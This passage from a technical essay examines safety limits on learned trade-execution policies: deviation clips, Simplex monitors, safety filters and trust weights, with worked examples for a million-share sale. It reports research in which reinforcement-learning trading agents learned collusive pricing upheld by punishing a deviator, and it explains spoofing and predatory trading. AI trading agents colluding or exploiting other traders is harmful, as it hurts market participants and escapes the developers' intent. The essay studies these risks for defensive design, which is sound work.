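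The PRA also found a weakness in testing. The firm had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. A firm could make the same mistake with a learned policy by testing the network and the clip separately but never sending an order of the wrong size through both.

### Traders who know the schedule

A trader who learns that someone must sell a million shares this week can sell first, wait for the seller to push the price down, and buy the shares back at the lower price. Economists call this predatory trading. The predator's sales lower the price before the seller begins, so the predator profits at the seller's expense. Barone and Lillo cite Brunnermeier and Pedersen, and Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, for the theory.

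In the million-share example, the seller's trades permanently lower the price by 25 cents. Suppose a predator sells short (sells borrowed shares) the day before the order starts and buys the shares back the day after it ends. The spread costs the predator 12.5 cents a share, and it also pays temporary impact when it sells and when it buys back. It can expect to earn at most about $800, by selling 13,000 shares and bearing the price risk for a week. The predator's trading costs the seller about $3,300.

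Predation is profitable when the seller's price impact lasts. If permanent impact were ten times as large, the seller would lower the price by $2.50. The predator would then sell 475,000 shares and expect to earn about $564,000, while the seller would lose an extra $1.19 million.

When the impact is mostly temporary, it can be more profitable to buy from the seller. On the first day of the Almgren–Chriss schedule, the seller accepts about $48.79 a share. Someone who buys a small amount at that price can expect to resell it for about $49.69 after the order is finished. Announcing the order can attract buyers who know that the selling will stop, and competition among them reduces the seller's price concession. According to Barone and Lillo's summary, Schöneborn and Schied conclude that the market's liquidity and the number of informed traders determine whether those traders prey on the order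 or supply liquidity to it.

Hyperliquid provides unusually direct evidence on what happens when others know the schedule, because its built-in TWAP orders publish their direction, size and duration before they trade. Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million unannounced ones. After they adjusted for duration and share of market volume, the announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points less during execution and left about 5 basis points less permanent impact. Between the announcement and the first trade, the price moved against the order by only about 0.1 basis points. Other traders placed more orders on the side the announced order needed to trade against.

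The traders chose whether to announce, so those with private information may have stayed hidden. Comparing orders by the same trader removes part of that problem, and permanent impact was still about 7 basis points lower for the announced orders. But the median announced order was worth about $9,100 and made up 0.45% of market volume while it traded, so the results provide little evidence about a $50 million order that makes up at least 4% of volume.

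Traders can't always keep an order secret. Barone and Lillo cite work by Battalio and colleagues on institutional orders that brokers sent in pieces to electronic trading firms. Each piece got a better price, but the whole order cost more because the firms quickly worked out that a large order was behind it.

A tight limit on the learned policy makes the order easier to predict. If δ = 0.2 and the policy must complete the order without exceeding the limit, an opponent who knows the schedule can estimate the number of unsold shares at any moment to within 10% of the order. Random changes within the limit hide the size of the next trade but not the direction, the total or the deadline. If the policy detects a predator, it can slow down by at most 20% and must soon catch up. A firm that fears predation has to change the schedule or the deadline.

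### False signals

An opponent can also influence the policy through its inputs, without access to the firm's computers. Many execution policies use the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. In a practice called spoofing, a manipulator places large sell orders with no intention of trading, waits for the policy to react to what looks like heavy selling, and then cancels the orders.

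A hard clip limits how far false signals can move a trade, whatever the network's output. On the first day of the million-share schedule, the average ten-minute trade is about 11,700 shares. With δ = 0.2, false signals can reduce it to no less than 9,400 shares or increase it to no more than 14,100. In the linear model, the larger trade lowers the price by an extra 23 cents for those ten minutes, so a manipulator who buys all 14,100 shares saves about $3,200. The clip makes this opportunity smaller, but it can recur every ten minutes.

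The δ² ceiling is less reliable against an opponent than against an ordinary error, because it assumes that future price moves are unrelated to the policy's deviations. A manipulator can cause the policy to delay selling and then sell heavily, leaving the policy with extra shares when the price falls. The resulting loss is proportional to δ rather than δ².

If the firm allows a clean-up trade outside the limit, repeated signals to wait also leave a large amount to trade at the end. A manipulator who caused the delay would know exactly when that final trade was coming. Requiring the policy to complete the order within the limit removes this opportunity.

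The clip also doesn't protect against false inputs to the schedule. If someone distorts the volume forecast behind a VWAP schedule, or the volatility estimate behind an Almgren–Chriss schedule, the clip keeps the policy within 20% of the distorted schedule.

### Two learned sellers in the same market

Other learned policies may be selling the same stock. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2024) studies two agents that each sell 100 shares over ten periods, with the price starting at $10. Both agents are risk-neutral. Each agent's trades temporarily worsen its own execution price, and both agents' trades permanently lower the stock's price.

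If the agents cooperated, both would follow TWAP. But each has a reason to sell before the other lowers the price, so both sell more at the start in the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither agent can improve by changing only its own. Under the equilibrium formula that Lillo and Macrì use, each agent sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last. The next table shows the expected cost of different combinations of plans in their model.

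| First seller's plan | Second seller's plan | First seller's cost | Second seller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWAP | TWAP | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Race | Race | $11.22 | $11.22 |
| TWAP | Race | $12.31 | $10.01 |
| 20% above TWAP, then 20% below | Race | $11.86 | $10.45 |

Cooperation saves each seller only 22 cents, or about 2 basis points of a $1,000 order. A seller who has to follow TWAP while the other races to sell pays $1.09 more than if both raced. With a deviation limit of 20%, the seller recovers less than half of that extra cost.

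Lillo and Macrì trained pairs of agents in this game without telling them to cooperate or compete. With almost no random price movement, the average costs in most runs fell between those of the race and joint TWAP. With moderate noise, about half the runs fell outside that range. In those runs, one agent sold faster and had lower costs at the slower agent's expense. The agents got information about each other only through the price, so a learned policy can come to exploit another without either developer intending it.

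Memory makes cooperation between agents more likely. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) found that costs fell below the Nash level more often and stayed there longer when agents could use recent prices and their own past trades.

In a later paper, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) look for what sustains this cooperation. They trained ten pairs of agents with PPO in a similar game, in which both sellers' trades determine a shared temporary impact. All ten pairs achieved costs below the Nash level. They then trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule, and the new agent found a profitable deviation. Finally, they forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation and let it act freely afterwards.

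The other agent responded by selling faster in periods two to five, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still held shares. In all 10,000 test cases, this cost the deviating agent more than it would have gained from deviating. The responding agent's average cost hardly changed. Koulouris and Campajola interpret this as a learned punishment that supports collusion.

Researchers disagree about that word. Lillo and Macrì describe work that attributes similar results in other markets to agents exploring too little during training. Koulouris and Campajola checked that their agents had tried trades on both sides of the Nash plan, and the forced deviation is stronger evidence than low costs alone. But their market had almost no random price movement, so the agents could detect very small changes in each other's behaviour. They leave tests with more noise and more agents to future work.

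A deviation limit wouldn't prevent this behaviour, because the responses were a few hundredths of a share per period, while the average trade was ten shares. If both firms used TWAP as the baseline, a tight limit would keep their policies close to the cooperative outcome.

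## Wrapping a learned controller around a trusted one

A deviation limit applies the same rule throughout a sale, whether the order is nearly finished or about to miss its deadline. Engineers who run untested controllers on aircraft and robots often use designs that respond to the situation. In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller acts freely until a monitor finds that its next action would make recovery impossible. A trusted fallback then takes over. A safety filter leaves safe actions alone and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. A residual policy, like the trading designs described so far, adds a correction to the trusted controller's action at every step.

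*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a rescue by a system of this kind. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

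The system did not depend on how the pilot made decisions. Similarly, engineers do not have to repeat the safety analysis each time they change a learned controller, which would suit a trading firm that often retrains its network. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system should add to the evidence that a controller is safe, not replace it.

### Simplex: switching before recovery becomes impossible

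The monitor has to check whether, after the next action, the fallback could still keep the system from breaking a safety rule. States from which it could are called recoverable. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but its state is not recoverable because its brakes cannot stop it in time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply this to a small simulated rover that drives towards a target between obstacles. The fallback first brakes as hard as it can. At each step, the program does the following:

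1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor simulates the rover for one step with that acceleration.
3. If the fallback could still stop the rover at a safe distance from every obstacle, the proposal goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

The rover's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its maximum deceleration. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, it needs 0.2 metres to stop. Phan and colleagues add a safe distance of 0.2 metres, plus another 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between the sensors. At full speed, the monitor therefore switches if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. At half speed, the threshold is 0.26 metres.

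The safety proof goes one step at a time. If the rover is in a recoverable state, every action that the monitor allows leads to another recoverable state, and so does every action of the fallback. The rover therefore stays recoverable whatever the network outputs, provided that it starts in a recoverable state, the fallback is correct, the program has access to the full state of the system, and the one-step prediction is accurate.

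In 10,000 simulated runs from random starting points, the monitor switched to the fallback in 456. While the fallback was in control, the program retrained the network on its mistakes. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without the monitor on 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these results are weak evidence of how the network would behave somewhere new, but the safety proof doesn't depend on them.

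Real systems sometimes omit part of what the proof requires. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes using Simplex to balance a real pendulum upright. The monitor checks the current state rather than the predicted one, because the computer has only a few milliseconds for each decision. The paper acknowledges that a full guarantee needs the prediction, since one bad action could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. This never happened in the tests, partly because the researchers estimated the recoverable region cautiously.

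Their monitor also switches if the network's output arrives late. A trading system needs the same protection, because near a deadline a policy that stops responding is as dangerous as one that makes bad decisions.

Simplex is still in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026), a research agenda for AI-equipped vehicles and drones, makes it the layer that enforces safety during operation.

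### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. Later designs return control to it automatically. If they did so as soon as the state became recoverable again, they might switch back and forth at every step, so they use a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away.

The rover's network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which it can lose control at full speed. This allows at least four steps before another switch. Nesti and colleagues use an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

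Phan and colleagues also describe a method that simulates the network ahead and returns control to it only if the simulation shows no switch back to the trusted controller. This works well if the simulation is accurate. For a trading policy, it would require simulating the market, whereas a simple margin requires only the number of shares and the time left.

### Checking a fallback that nobody has verified

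Proving that a fallback is always safe can be hard, especially if it is a neural network or a complicated optimiser. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation.

At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, and the fallback adds a complete plan for what to do afterwards. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe at every step and stays safe indefinitely after its last command, the monitor stores it and carries out the first action. If not, or if the check takes too long, the system continues with the plan the monitor stored earlier, which passed the same check, so the system always has a safe way to continue.

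The safety theorem requires an initial safe plan, an accurate model of the system, and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe plan. It assumes nothing about the quality of either controller. But a monitor that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that the learned controller keeps full control if each of its actions leaves a safe way to continue, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

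The design was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions between two aircraft, adapted for larger groups. With three aircraft and no check on the plans, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the unchecked networks were also safe, but they made much larger detours. The closest distance was 5,342 feet, compared with 1,600 feet for the checked system.

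The same check is much simpler for a sell order. A plan is a list of the remaining trades, and the program only has to confirm that each is within the participation cap and that they add up to the number of unsold shares. Any optimiser, or even another network, could produce the plan. The cap is hard to know in advance, though, because it depends on future market volume.

### When an order is recoverable

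Suppose a firm requires the whole order to be complete by the deadline and allows sales of at most C shares a day. With D days left and y shares unsold, the order is recoverable if

y ≤ C × D

This rule applies to a fallback that can trade at the cap every day. If the fallback follows a particular schedule, the schedule's largest trade must also fit within the cap. The Almgren–Chriss schedule sells the most on its first day, so a fallback that restarts it needs a lot of capacity immediately. The next table shows the most unsold shares each fallback can handle in the million-share example, with a cap of 500,000 shares a day.

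| Days left | Equal trades | Almgren–Chriss, restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500,000 | 1,092,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 1,075,000 |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | 1,021,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 862,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

If the policy has sold nothing after two days, the restarted Almgren–Chriss schedule first sells about 490,000 shares, which the cap allows. After three days without sales, it would first sell about 580,000 and break the cap, although two equal trades of 500,000 would still comply. A monitor that relies on this fallback must therefore reject any sale of fewer than about 138,000 shares on the third day.

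A good baseline may not be a good fallback, because late in a delayed sale the cap may not allow the schedule's large first trade.

The firm can fix this by having the fallback recompute the schedule every day and sell the smaller of the Almgren–Chriss amount and the cap. If the fallback sells the full cap, the unsold shares and the remaining capacity both fall by C, so the order stays recoverable. If it sells the Almgren–Chriss amount, the order also stays recoverable, because the first trade in that schedule is the largest and is therefore at least as large as an equal trade would be. This fallback can handle every case in the column for equal trades.

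Because the cap is a share of market volume, the calculation needs a cautious volume estimate. If volume could fall to three million shares a day, the firm can count on selling only 300,000 a day. The policy must then have sold at least 100,000 shares by the end of the second day, 400,000 by the end of the third and 700,000 by the end of the fourth. If the exchange might halt trading on the last day, the firm has to treat the fourth day as the deadline.

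The fallback also needs spare capacity. If a million shares remain with two days left, it must sell the daily maximum of 500,000 on both days, so it can never return control to the learned policy. The pendulum's fallback, by contrast, moves the pendulum back towards the centre of the safe region. A trading monitor should therefore switch earlier, for instance when the unsold shares would need more than 80% of the remaining capacity. If 800,000 shares remain with two days left, the fallback can sell 500,000 on the first day. The other 300,000 need only 60% of the last day's capacity, so the learned policy could resume.

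Stopping is a safe fallback for the rover, but a seller who stops will miss the deadline. Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas whose fallback turns off the insulin pump, because too much insulin is the main danger. In a sale, the fallback has to keep selling if the order is correct, but stop if someone has typed in the wrong size, as at Citigroup. The rule y ≤ C × D doesn't detect a wrong order size, so the firm still needs an independent limit on order size.

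The rule also does little to limit cost. Selling nothing for three days and then the full cap on the last two keeps the order recoverable throughout, but the schedule-dependent cost is about $3.0 million higher than under the Almgren–Chriss schedule, mostly because of the extra timing risk. To limit cost, a firm has to include it in the definition of recoverable, and the next section covers this approach.

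### Safety filters: making the smallest safe change

When a Simplex monitor rejects a learned controller's proposed action, the fallback does not take the proposal into account. A safety filter, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, keeps the action as close as possible to the proposal while keeping the system safe.

Suppose 700,000 shares remain with two days left, and the policy proposes selling 100,000. That would leave 600,000 for the last day, above the cap of 500,000. A Simplex fallback that makes equal trades would sell 350,000. A safety filter would raise the sale only to 200,000, the smallest amount that keeps the order recoverable. The filter stays closer to the policy's proposal, but it leaves no spare capacity, so the policy must sell 500,000 shares on the last day whatever happens.

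Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or positive when the system is within its limits and negative when it is not. For the order, h can be the spare capacity C × D − y. The filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − θ) × h(current state)

where θ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. This proof assumes that the program predicts the next state correctly and that at least one action satisfies the condition at every step.

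With θ = 1, the filter intervenes only when necessary. A smaller θ makes it intervene earlier by limiting how quickly the policy uses up spare capacity. At the start of the million-share sale, the spare capacity is 1.5 million shares. With θ = 0.25, at least 1,125,000 shares of spare capacity must remain after the first day, so the policy has to sell at least 125,000 shares that day, whereas with θ = 1 it would not have to sell any.

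But such a rule can easily leave no permitted action, as it does on the last day of the order. Spare capacity is positive before that day's trade and zero once the order is complete, so with θ = 0.25 even selling every remaining share, which is what the firm wants, fails the condition. The rule works for a pendulum that has to stay balanced indefinitely, but an order's spare capacity always disappears at the deadline. A firm can avoid this problem by setting θ = 1.

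### A safety filter for hedging

The nearest financial system is the one that Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, designed to hedge positions that depend on the S&P 500 and the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Hedging means trading to offset the risk of existing positions. A network proposes trades, and a safety filter then adjusts them to satisfy a set of rules:

- Exposure to the market must stay within a band around its target.
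- Each trade must stay within size limits.
- Each trade must not differ too much from the previous one.
- The direction of the trade must agree with several separate signals.
- Barrier functions can enforce further limits, such as a maximum amount of borrowing.

At each step, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that here looks for a trade that meets the rules, stays close to the learned policy's proposal and keeps trading costs low. Zhang proves that this is equivalent to shifting the proposal towards cheaper trades and then finding the closest permitted one. The filter can therefore change a proposal that already meets every rule.

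Zhang also proves that a system within its barrier limits will still be within them after the next step, provided that the market differs from the model by no more than a known amount and the barrier conditions include a margin large enough to cover that difference. The limit on extra losses from price moves in the δ analysis likewise depends on assuming a largest possible surprise.

Sometimes no trade satisfies every rule. The program can then violate the barrier conditions by an amount called slack, which is heavily penalised in the optimisation. The other rules have no slack. If the direction rule requires a minimum level of agreement and two signals point in opposite directions, nothing satisfies the rule, not even making no trade.

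When the program uses slack or finds no solution, the system adds a penalty to the network's training reward and records the event. In live operation, Zhang says staff should partly freeze trading and review the rules if the program uses slack, and switch to a simpler baseline if it finds no solution. But Zhang states that the safety guarantee does not hold in these cases. A partial freeze could also make matters worse for someone with a large order to finish.

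Zhang tested the system only in simulated markets. It never broke a strict limit when the program found a solution without slack, which the theorem already implies. Cases without a solution were rare, but the simulation left out market news, sudden jumps and much of the detail of real trading, so such cases could be more common in practice.

The comparisons between versions of the system are more informative. A network trained to maximise average profit kept its positions within limits when it used the filter, but its worst losses were larger than those of a network trained to reduce such losses. Zhang gives these results mainly as charts and directions of change, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

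### Residual policies: correcting every action

A residual policy can change every action the trusted controller chooses, so the policy's safety depends on how large a correction the system can tolerate.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) gives conditions under which the combined controller is stable. It starts with a certified controller and a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that decreases at every step under that controller. Under the combined controller, the measure must still fall by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease guaranteed by the certified controller. The system must also stay within a known region, and the program turns the correction off close to the target. If these conditions hold everywhere in the region, the system stays in it and settles at the target when it starts nearby.

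Limited corrections to a trading schedule have a similar structure. The number of unsold shares measures the distance from completion, and a policy that sells 20% less than the scheduled fraction still reduces that number in every period. Requiring the policy to sell all remaining shares in the last period has the same purpose as turning off the correction near the target.

Without such conditions, a reliable base controller doesn't make the combination reliable. In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026) trained a residual policy to correct a steering controller for one-tenth-scale racing cars. The next table shows their simulated results. The times are for five laps, with five seconds added for each collision.

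| Controller | Training tracks | New tracks | Collisions per lap on new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 53.85 s | 53.67 s | 0 |
| Base controller with learned correction | 49.84 s | 58.03 s | 0.22 |

The correction saved about four seconds on the 15 training tracks but made the car slower and less safe, on average, on six new ones. Almost all of the decline came from one track, where the car averaged 1.24 collisions per lap. On the other five, it was on average about 1.6 seconds faster than with the base controller alone. A firm that tested a trading policy only in similarly easy conditions, such as five calm months, would conclude that the correction was an improvement.

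### Training with a limit in place

A residual policy can start training with a correction of zero, as in the earlier robotics example. Cao and colleagues do this by setting the weights in the network's final layers to zero.

Training still involves trying random actions, so starting from a safe controller does not make every trial safe. The racing car with a learned correction did collide during training, but it had fewer than 1,500 collisions, far fewer than a network that started without a base controller.

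Cao and colleagues try to keep every version of the policy safe during training. Before accepting a change to the network's weights, their program uses earlier changes to estimate how the new one will affect safety, reduces it if necessary and tests the result. If the new policy fails, the program makes a more cautious estimate and tries again. They report that this rejected unsafe updates even when the network was learning from a deliberately harmful example. In principle, this keeps every version safe, but the program tests only a chosen set of scenarios, so a trading policy could pass them all and still fail in a market unlike any of them.

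Under a hard clip, all outputs beyond the limit on the same side produce the same trade and the same reward. With δ = 0.2, outputs of −35% and −80% both become −20%, so the reward does not discourage the network from drifting towards −80%. If the firm later raises δ to 0.5, a network that outputs −35% will trade 35% below the schedule, while one that outputs −80% will trade 50% below it. The firm therefore has to test a policy again whenever it loosens the limit.

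Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth limits, which level the output off gradually as it nears the boundary. For example, the program can multiply 20% by tanh z, where z is the network's output and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Every change in z then changes the trade, but a small change at z = 3 has only about 1% of the effect it has at z = 0. A policy that moves close to the limit early in training may therefore take a long time to move back.

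Filters that replace actions can also keep the network from learning what it did wrong. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a simulated pendulum. In the first, the program replaced every unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. In the second, it trained the network on the original action with a large penalty, then used the fallback to end the trial safely.

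In tests from 1,000 starting positions without a filter, the network trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 of the 500 steps on average. The network trained with penalties never did. The results were the same with a second training algorithm, and replacing bad actions with random safe ones didn't help. A filter would have kept the first network safe, but the network would have relied on it constantly.

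A trading firm should record what the network proposed and penalize the network when the limit changes the trade. If the record contained only the corrected trades, a policy that proposed trades outside the limit would look as if it had stayed within it.

### When the filter makes most of the decisions

A system can be safe and still make poor use of a learned policy if the safety filter changes most of the policy's actions. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) report that the filter in their earlier work on a seven-joint robot arm intervened in up to about 70% of cases. They attribute this to training the policy and the filter as opponents, not to a basic weakness of residual policies.

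They prove that the best policy that always obeys the safety constraint never triggers the filter. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a filter has nothing to change if every action is already allowed. Reducing the policy's average distance outside the safe set doesn't always make the filter intervene less often, although they argue that it does. A trading policy that always proposes one share too many triggers the filter every time, even though its average distance from the limit is only one share. The new experiments use a two-joint arm, so they don't test the explanation for the 70% figure on the original arm.

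A trading policy can be good even if its intervention rate is high. In the earlier calculation, a limit equal to the typical ideal shift clips about a third of the ideal trades but preserves about 85% of the gain. But a policy that is below the lower limit in every period sells 20% less than scheduled until the completion rule forces it to catch up, and a single line of code could produce the same trades. The firm should therefore record how often the limit changes a trade and in which direction, because a policy that responds to useful signals should reach both the upper and lower limits.

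### Removing the base controller during training

Trumpp and colleagues argue that a base controller helps at the start of training but hinders later, when the network has to keep counteracting it. Their method gradually reduces the base controller's contribution to zero over the first quarter of training, leaving the network in sole control.

On the six new tracks, this network averaged 47.11 seconds for five laps with no collisions. The car with a permanent base controller took 58.03 seconds, or about 52.3 seconds without the track where it crashed most often, so avoiding those crashes explains only part of the improvement. A network trained without a base controller took 51.78 seconds and had 0.07 collisions per lap, so the temporary base controller helped training even though the final network no longer needed it. Removing the base controller more slowly brought performance closer to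 that of ordinary residual learning.

The method also worked on a real car, where the network completed five laps of a track it had not trained on in 30.5 seconds, compared with 34.4 seconds for the network trained from scratch. But Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up the explicit constraints that engineers can verify in a classical controller. The absence of collisions on the tracks they tested does not guarantee that the car would avoid them on others.

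A trading firm could use the Almgren–Chriss schedule in the same way, as a starting point that disappears during training. If the firm then clipped the finished policy to within 20% of the schedule, many trades might hit the limit, because the policy had learned to trade without one. The firm could instead run the policy under a Simplex monitor, with the capped Almgren–Chriss schedule as the fallback. The order would still finish on time if market volume stayed above the assumed minimum, but the δ² ceiling on excess cost would no longer apply.

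## Limits on cost relative to the baseline

A monitor that checks only whether an order can still finish on time allows some expensive plans. To prevent this, a firm can limit how much more the policy's trades may cost in total than the Almgren–Chriss schedule, without restricting individual trades. The policy can then depart further from the schedule when doing so adds less cost.

### A budget in dollars

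In the Almgren–Chriss model, the program can check exactly whether a trade would keep the policy within a budget for excess cost over the original schedule. Before each trade, it adds up the schedule-dependent cost so far, the cost of the proposed trade, and the cost of finishing with a restarted Almgren–Chriss schedule. It allows the trade if the total is no more than the original schedule's cost plus the budget. Once the policy has spent the budget, it must follow the restarted schedule, which adds no further excess.

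Suppose the budget for the million-share order is $43,500, which is also the maximum excess cost for δ = 0.2. On the first day the policy can sell between 358,400 and 557,600 shares, which is within about 22% of the scheduled amount. If it follows the schedule for three days, it can sell anywhere from none to all of the 147,900 remaining shares on the fourth. With δ = 0.2 and completion inside the limit, it could sell only between 73,400 and 98,200 shares that day.

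The program has to include the cost of selling the remaining shares because the cost so far can be misleading. If the policy sells 275,400 shares on the first day, that day's impact and risk penalty are 14% lower than the schedule's. But so many shares remain that, even with the best way to finish, the whole sale costs 13% more than the schedule.

### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists call an algorithm "learning-augmented" if it uses predictions but limits the harm from wrong ones. They usually measure performance by the competitive ratio, which is the algorithm's cost divided by the cost of the best plan chosen with full knowledge of the future.

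An algorithm's *consistency* is the highest ratio of its cost to the best plan's cost when the predictions are exactly right. Its *robustness* is the highest ratio however wrong the predictions are. An algorithm that is 1.1-consistent and 3-robust costs at most 10% more than the best plan if the predictions are perfect, and at most three times as much otherwise.

An algorithm can score well on both consistency and robustness and still be almost useless. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that follows a forecast until the accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores it. With a tiny threshold, the controller has perfect consistency and nearly the best possible robustness, but a rounding error can make it discard a good forecast. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, makes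 the general point that an algorithm with the best available pair of values may still perform badly when errors are small but not zero.

### Mixing by a trust weight

Li and colleagues therefore propose a gradual method. They study linear-quadratic control, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and action, plus a disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squared states and actions. The controller starts with a forecast of every disturbance.

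The trusted controller ignores the forecasts and acts as if there will be no disturbances. A controller that fully believes the forecasts takes the same action plus a correction that is linear in them. The proposed controller multiplies this correction by a trust weight w between 0 and 1. Its competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2h × min( w²e/B + (1 − w)²/c, 1/c + w²F/B )

Here B is the cost of the best plan, e is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors, and F is the same weighted sum for the squared forecasts themselves. The constants h and c depend on the system. If the forecasts are perfect, e is zero and the bound falls to 1 as w approaches 1. If w is zero, the bound is 1 + 2h/c regardless of the forecasts. For any other w, the protection against bad forecasts depends on F, so it weakens as the forecasts get larger. Li and colleagues assume that forecasts stay within some finite range.

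The best weight w depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, which the controller doesn't know in advance. A self-tuning version resets w at every step to the value that would have worked best so far. One term in its bound depends on forecast error and levels off as that error grows, but another term grows with the square of how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot following an unknown path, on electric-vehicle charging and on balancing a pole on a cart. In the robot and charging tests, they repeated each experiment with different random errors and reported the worst result. The self-tuning controller did nearly as well as the best fixed weight at each level of error. The method also worked on the pole, which isn't a linear system. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) later extends the approach to nonlinear systems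 with constraints.

### Where a sell order fits the theory

A sell order has much of the structure the theory requires. The state is the number of unsold shares, the action is the number sold, and the schedule-dependent cost is a sum of squares. A price trend affects the cost rather than the number of shares, but algebra turns it into a moving target for the holding, much like the robot's path. The theory also requires λ and η′ to be positive, so it does not cover a seller who ignores risk.

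Other assumptions fail:

- The theory penalises a holding left at the end but does not forbid it, so it has no completion constraint. It also allows the controller to buy.
- The competitive ratio requires the best plan's cost to be positive. If the price rises by $1 a day, the best plan for the million-share order has a total cost of about −$297,000, even with the risk penalty included.
- The self-tuning controller observes each disturbance after it happens. A trader observes only the price, which mixes the trend with random moves and the effect of the trader's own sales.

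The last problem makes self-tuning impractical within one order. With daily moves of 95 cents, an estimate of the trend from five days of prices has a standard error of 42 cents a day. The firm would have to tune w across orders instead. If the forecasts are typically 20 cents a day, it would need about 450 orders to estimate the best w to within 0.1. If trends were independent from one period to the next, the variation term in the self-tuning bound would also be large enough to make the bound useless.

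### What a trust weight does to an order

Li and colleagues do not apply their method to trading, but the result for a constant trend follows from the earlier formula for the excess cost. Suppose the true trend is m dollars a day and the forecast is m̂. The best correction to the schedule is proportional to the trend, so a trader with trust weight w makes the correction that would be best for a trend of q = wm̂. This earns 2Cqm from the true trend and costs Cq² in extra impact and risk, where C is a constant. The net gain is

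2Cqm − Cq² = Cm² − C(wm̂ − m)²

The best plan gains Cm². The trader therefore loses C(wm̂ − m)² compared with the best plan, while a trader who ignores the forecast loses Cm². In the million-share example, C is about $530,800, which matches the earlier gain of $132,700 for a trend of 50 cents. The formula holds while q is between about −28 cents and $2.09. Outside that range, the correction would make the trader buy shares or sell more than the order contains. Baldacci and Benveniste (2020) extend the liquidation problem to trends that change randomly.

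The mixture beats the schedule if the weighted forecast wm̂ has the same sign as the true trend m and is less than twice as large as m. Suppose the true trend is 20 cents and the forecast is 60 cents. Ignoring the forecast loses $21,200 compared with the best plan, and trusting it fully loses $84,900. With w = 0.5, the loss is only $5,300. If the forecast has the wrong sign, any positive weight makes the result worse.

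A small weight can also make a poor forecast useful. Suppose the trend is always 20 cents up or down and the forecast gets the direction right 60% of the time. Giving the forecast full weight loses an average of $12,700 an order compared with the schedule. The best weight is 0.2, which gains an average of about $850.

The weight alone does not limit the loss from a wrong forecast. Suppose a misplaced decimal point turns a forecast of 40 cents into $4, and the price actually has no trend. With w = 0.5, the policy trades as if the price will rise by $2 a day. It sells only about 19,300 shares on the first day, and the order costs $2.12 million more than under the schedule. Halving w would cut this loss to a quarter, but a forecast twice as large would bring it back to $2.12 million.

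If there is no trend, a hard limit of δ = 0.2, with the order completed within that limit, would keep the excess below $43,500 however large the forecast was. The firm could instead clip the forecast. With w = 0.5 and forecasts clipped at 50 cents, a false forecast costs at most $33,200 when there is no trend. But clipping protects only against bad forecasts, while a limit on trades also protects against errors in the code that turns forecasts into trades.

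### Mixing whole policies

A firm can also average the schedule's action with a network's, without knowing what the network predicts. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies an algorithm that moves the learned action to the nearest point within a set distance of the trusted one. If that distance is w times the gap between the two actions, the result is their weighted average, with weight w on the learned action. A trust weight therefore works like a deviation limit that widens as the network's action gets further from the schedule's. The paper's robustness guarantee relies on a bounded set of possible actions.

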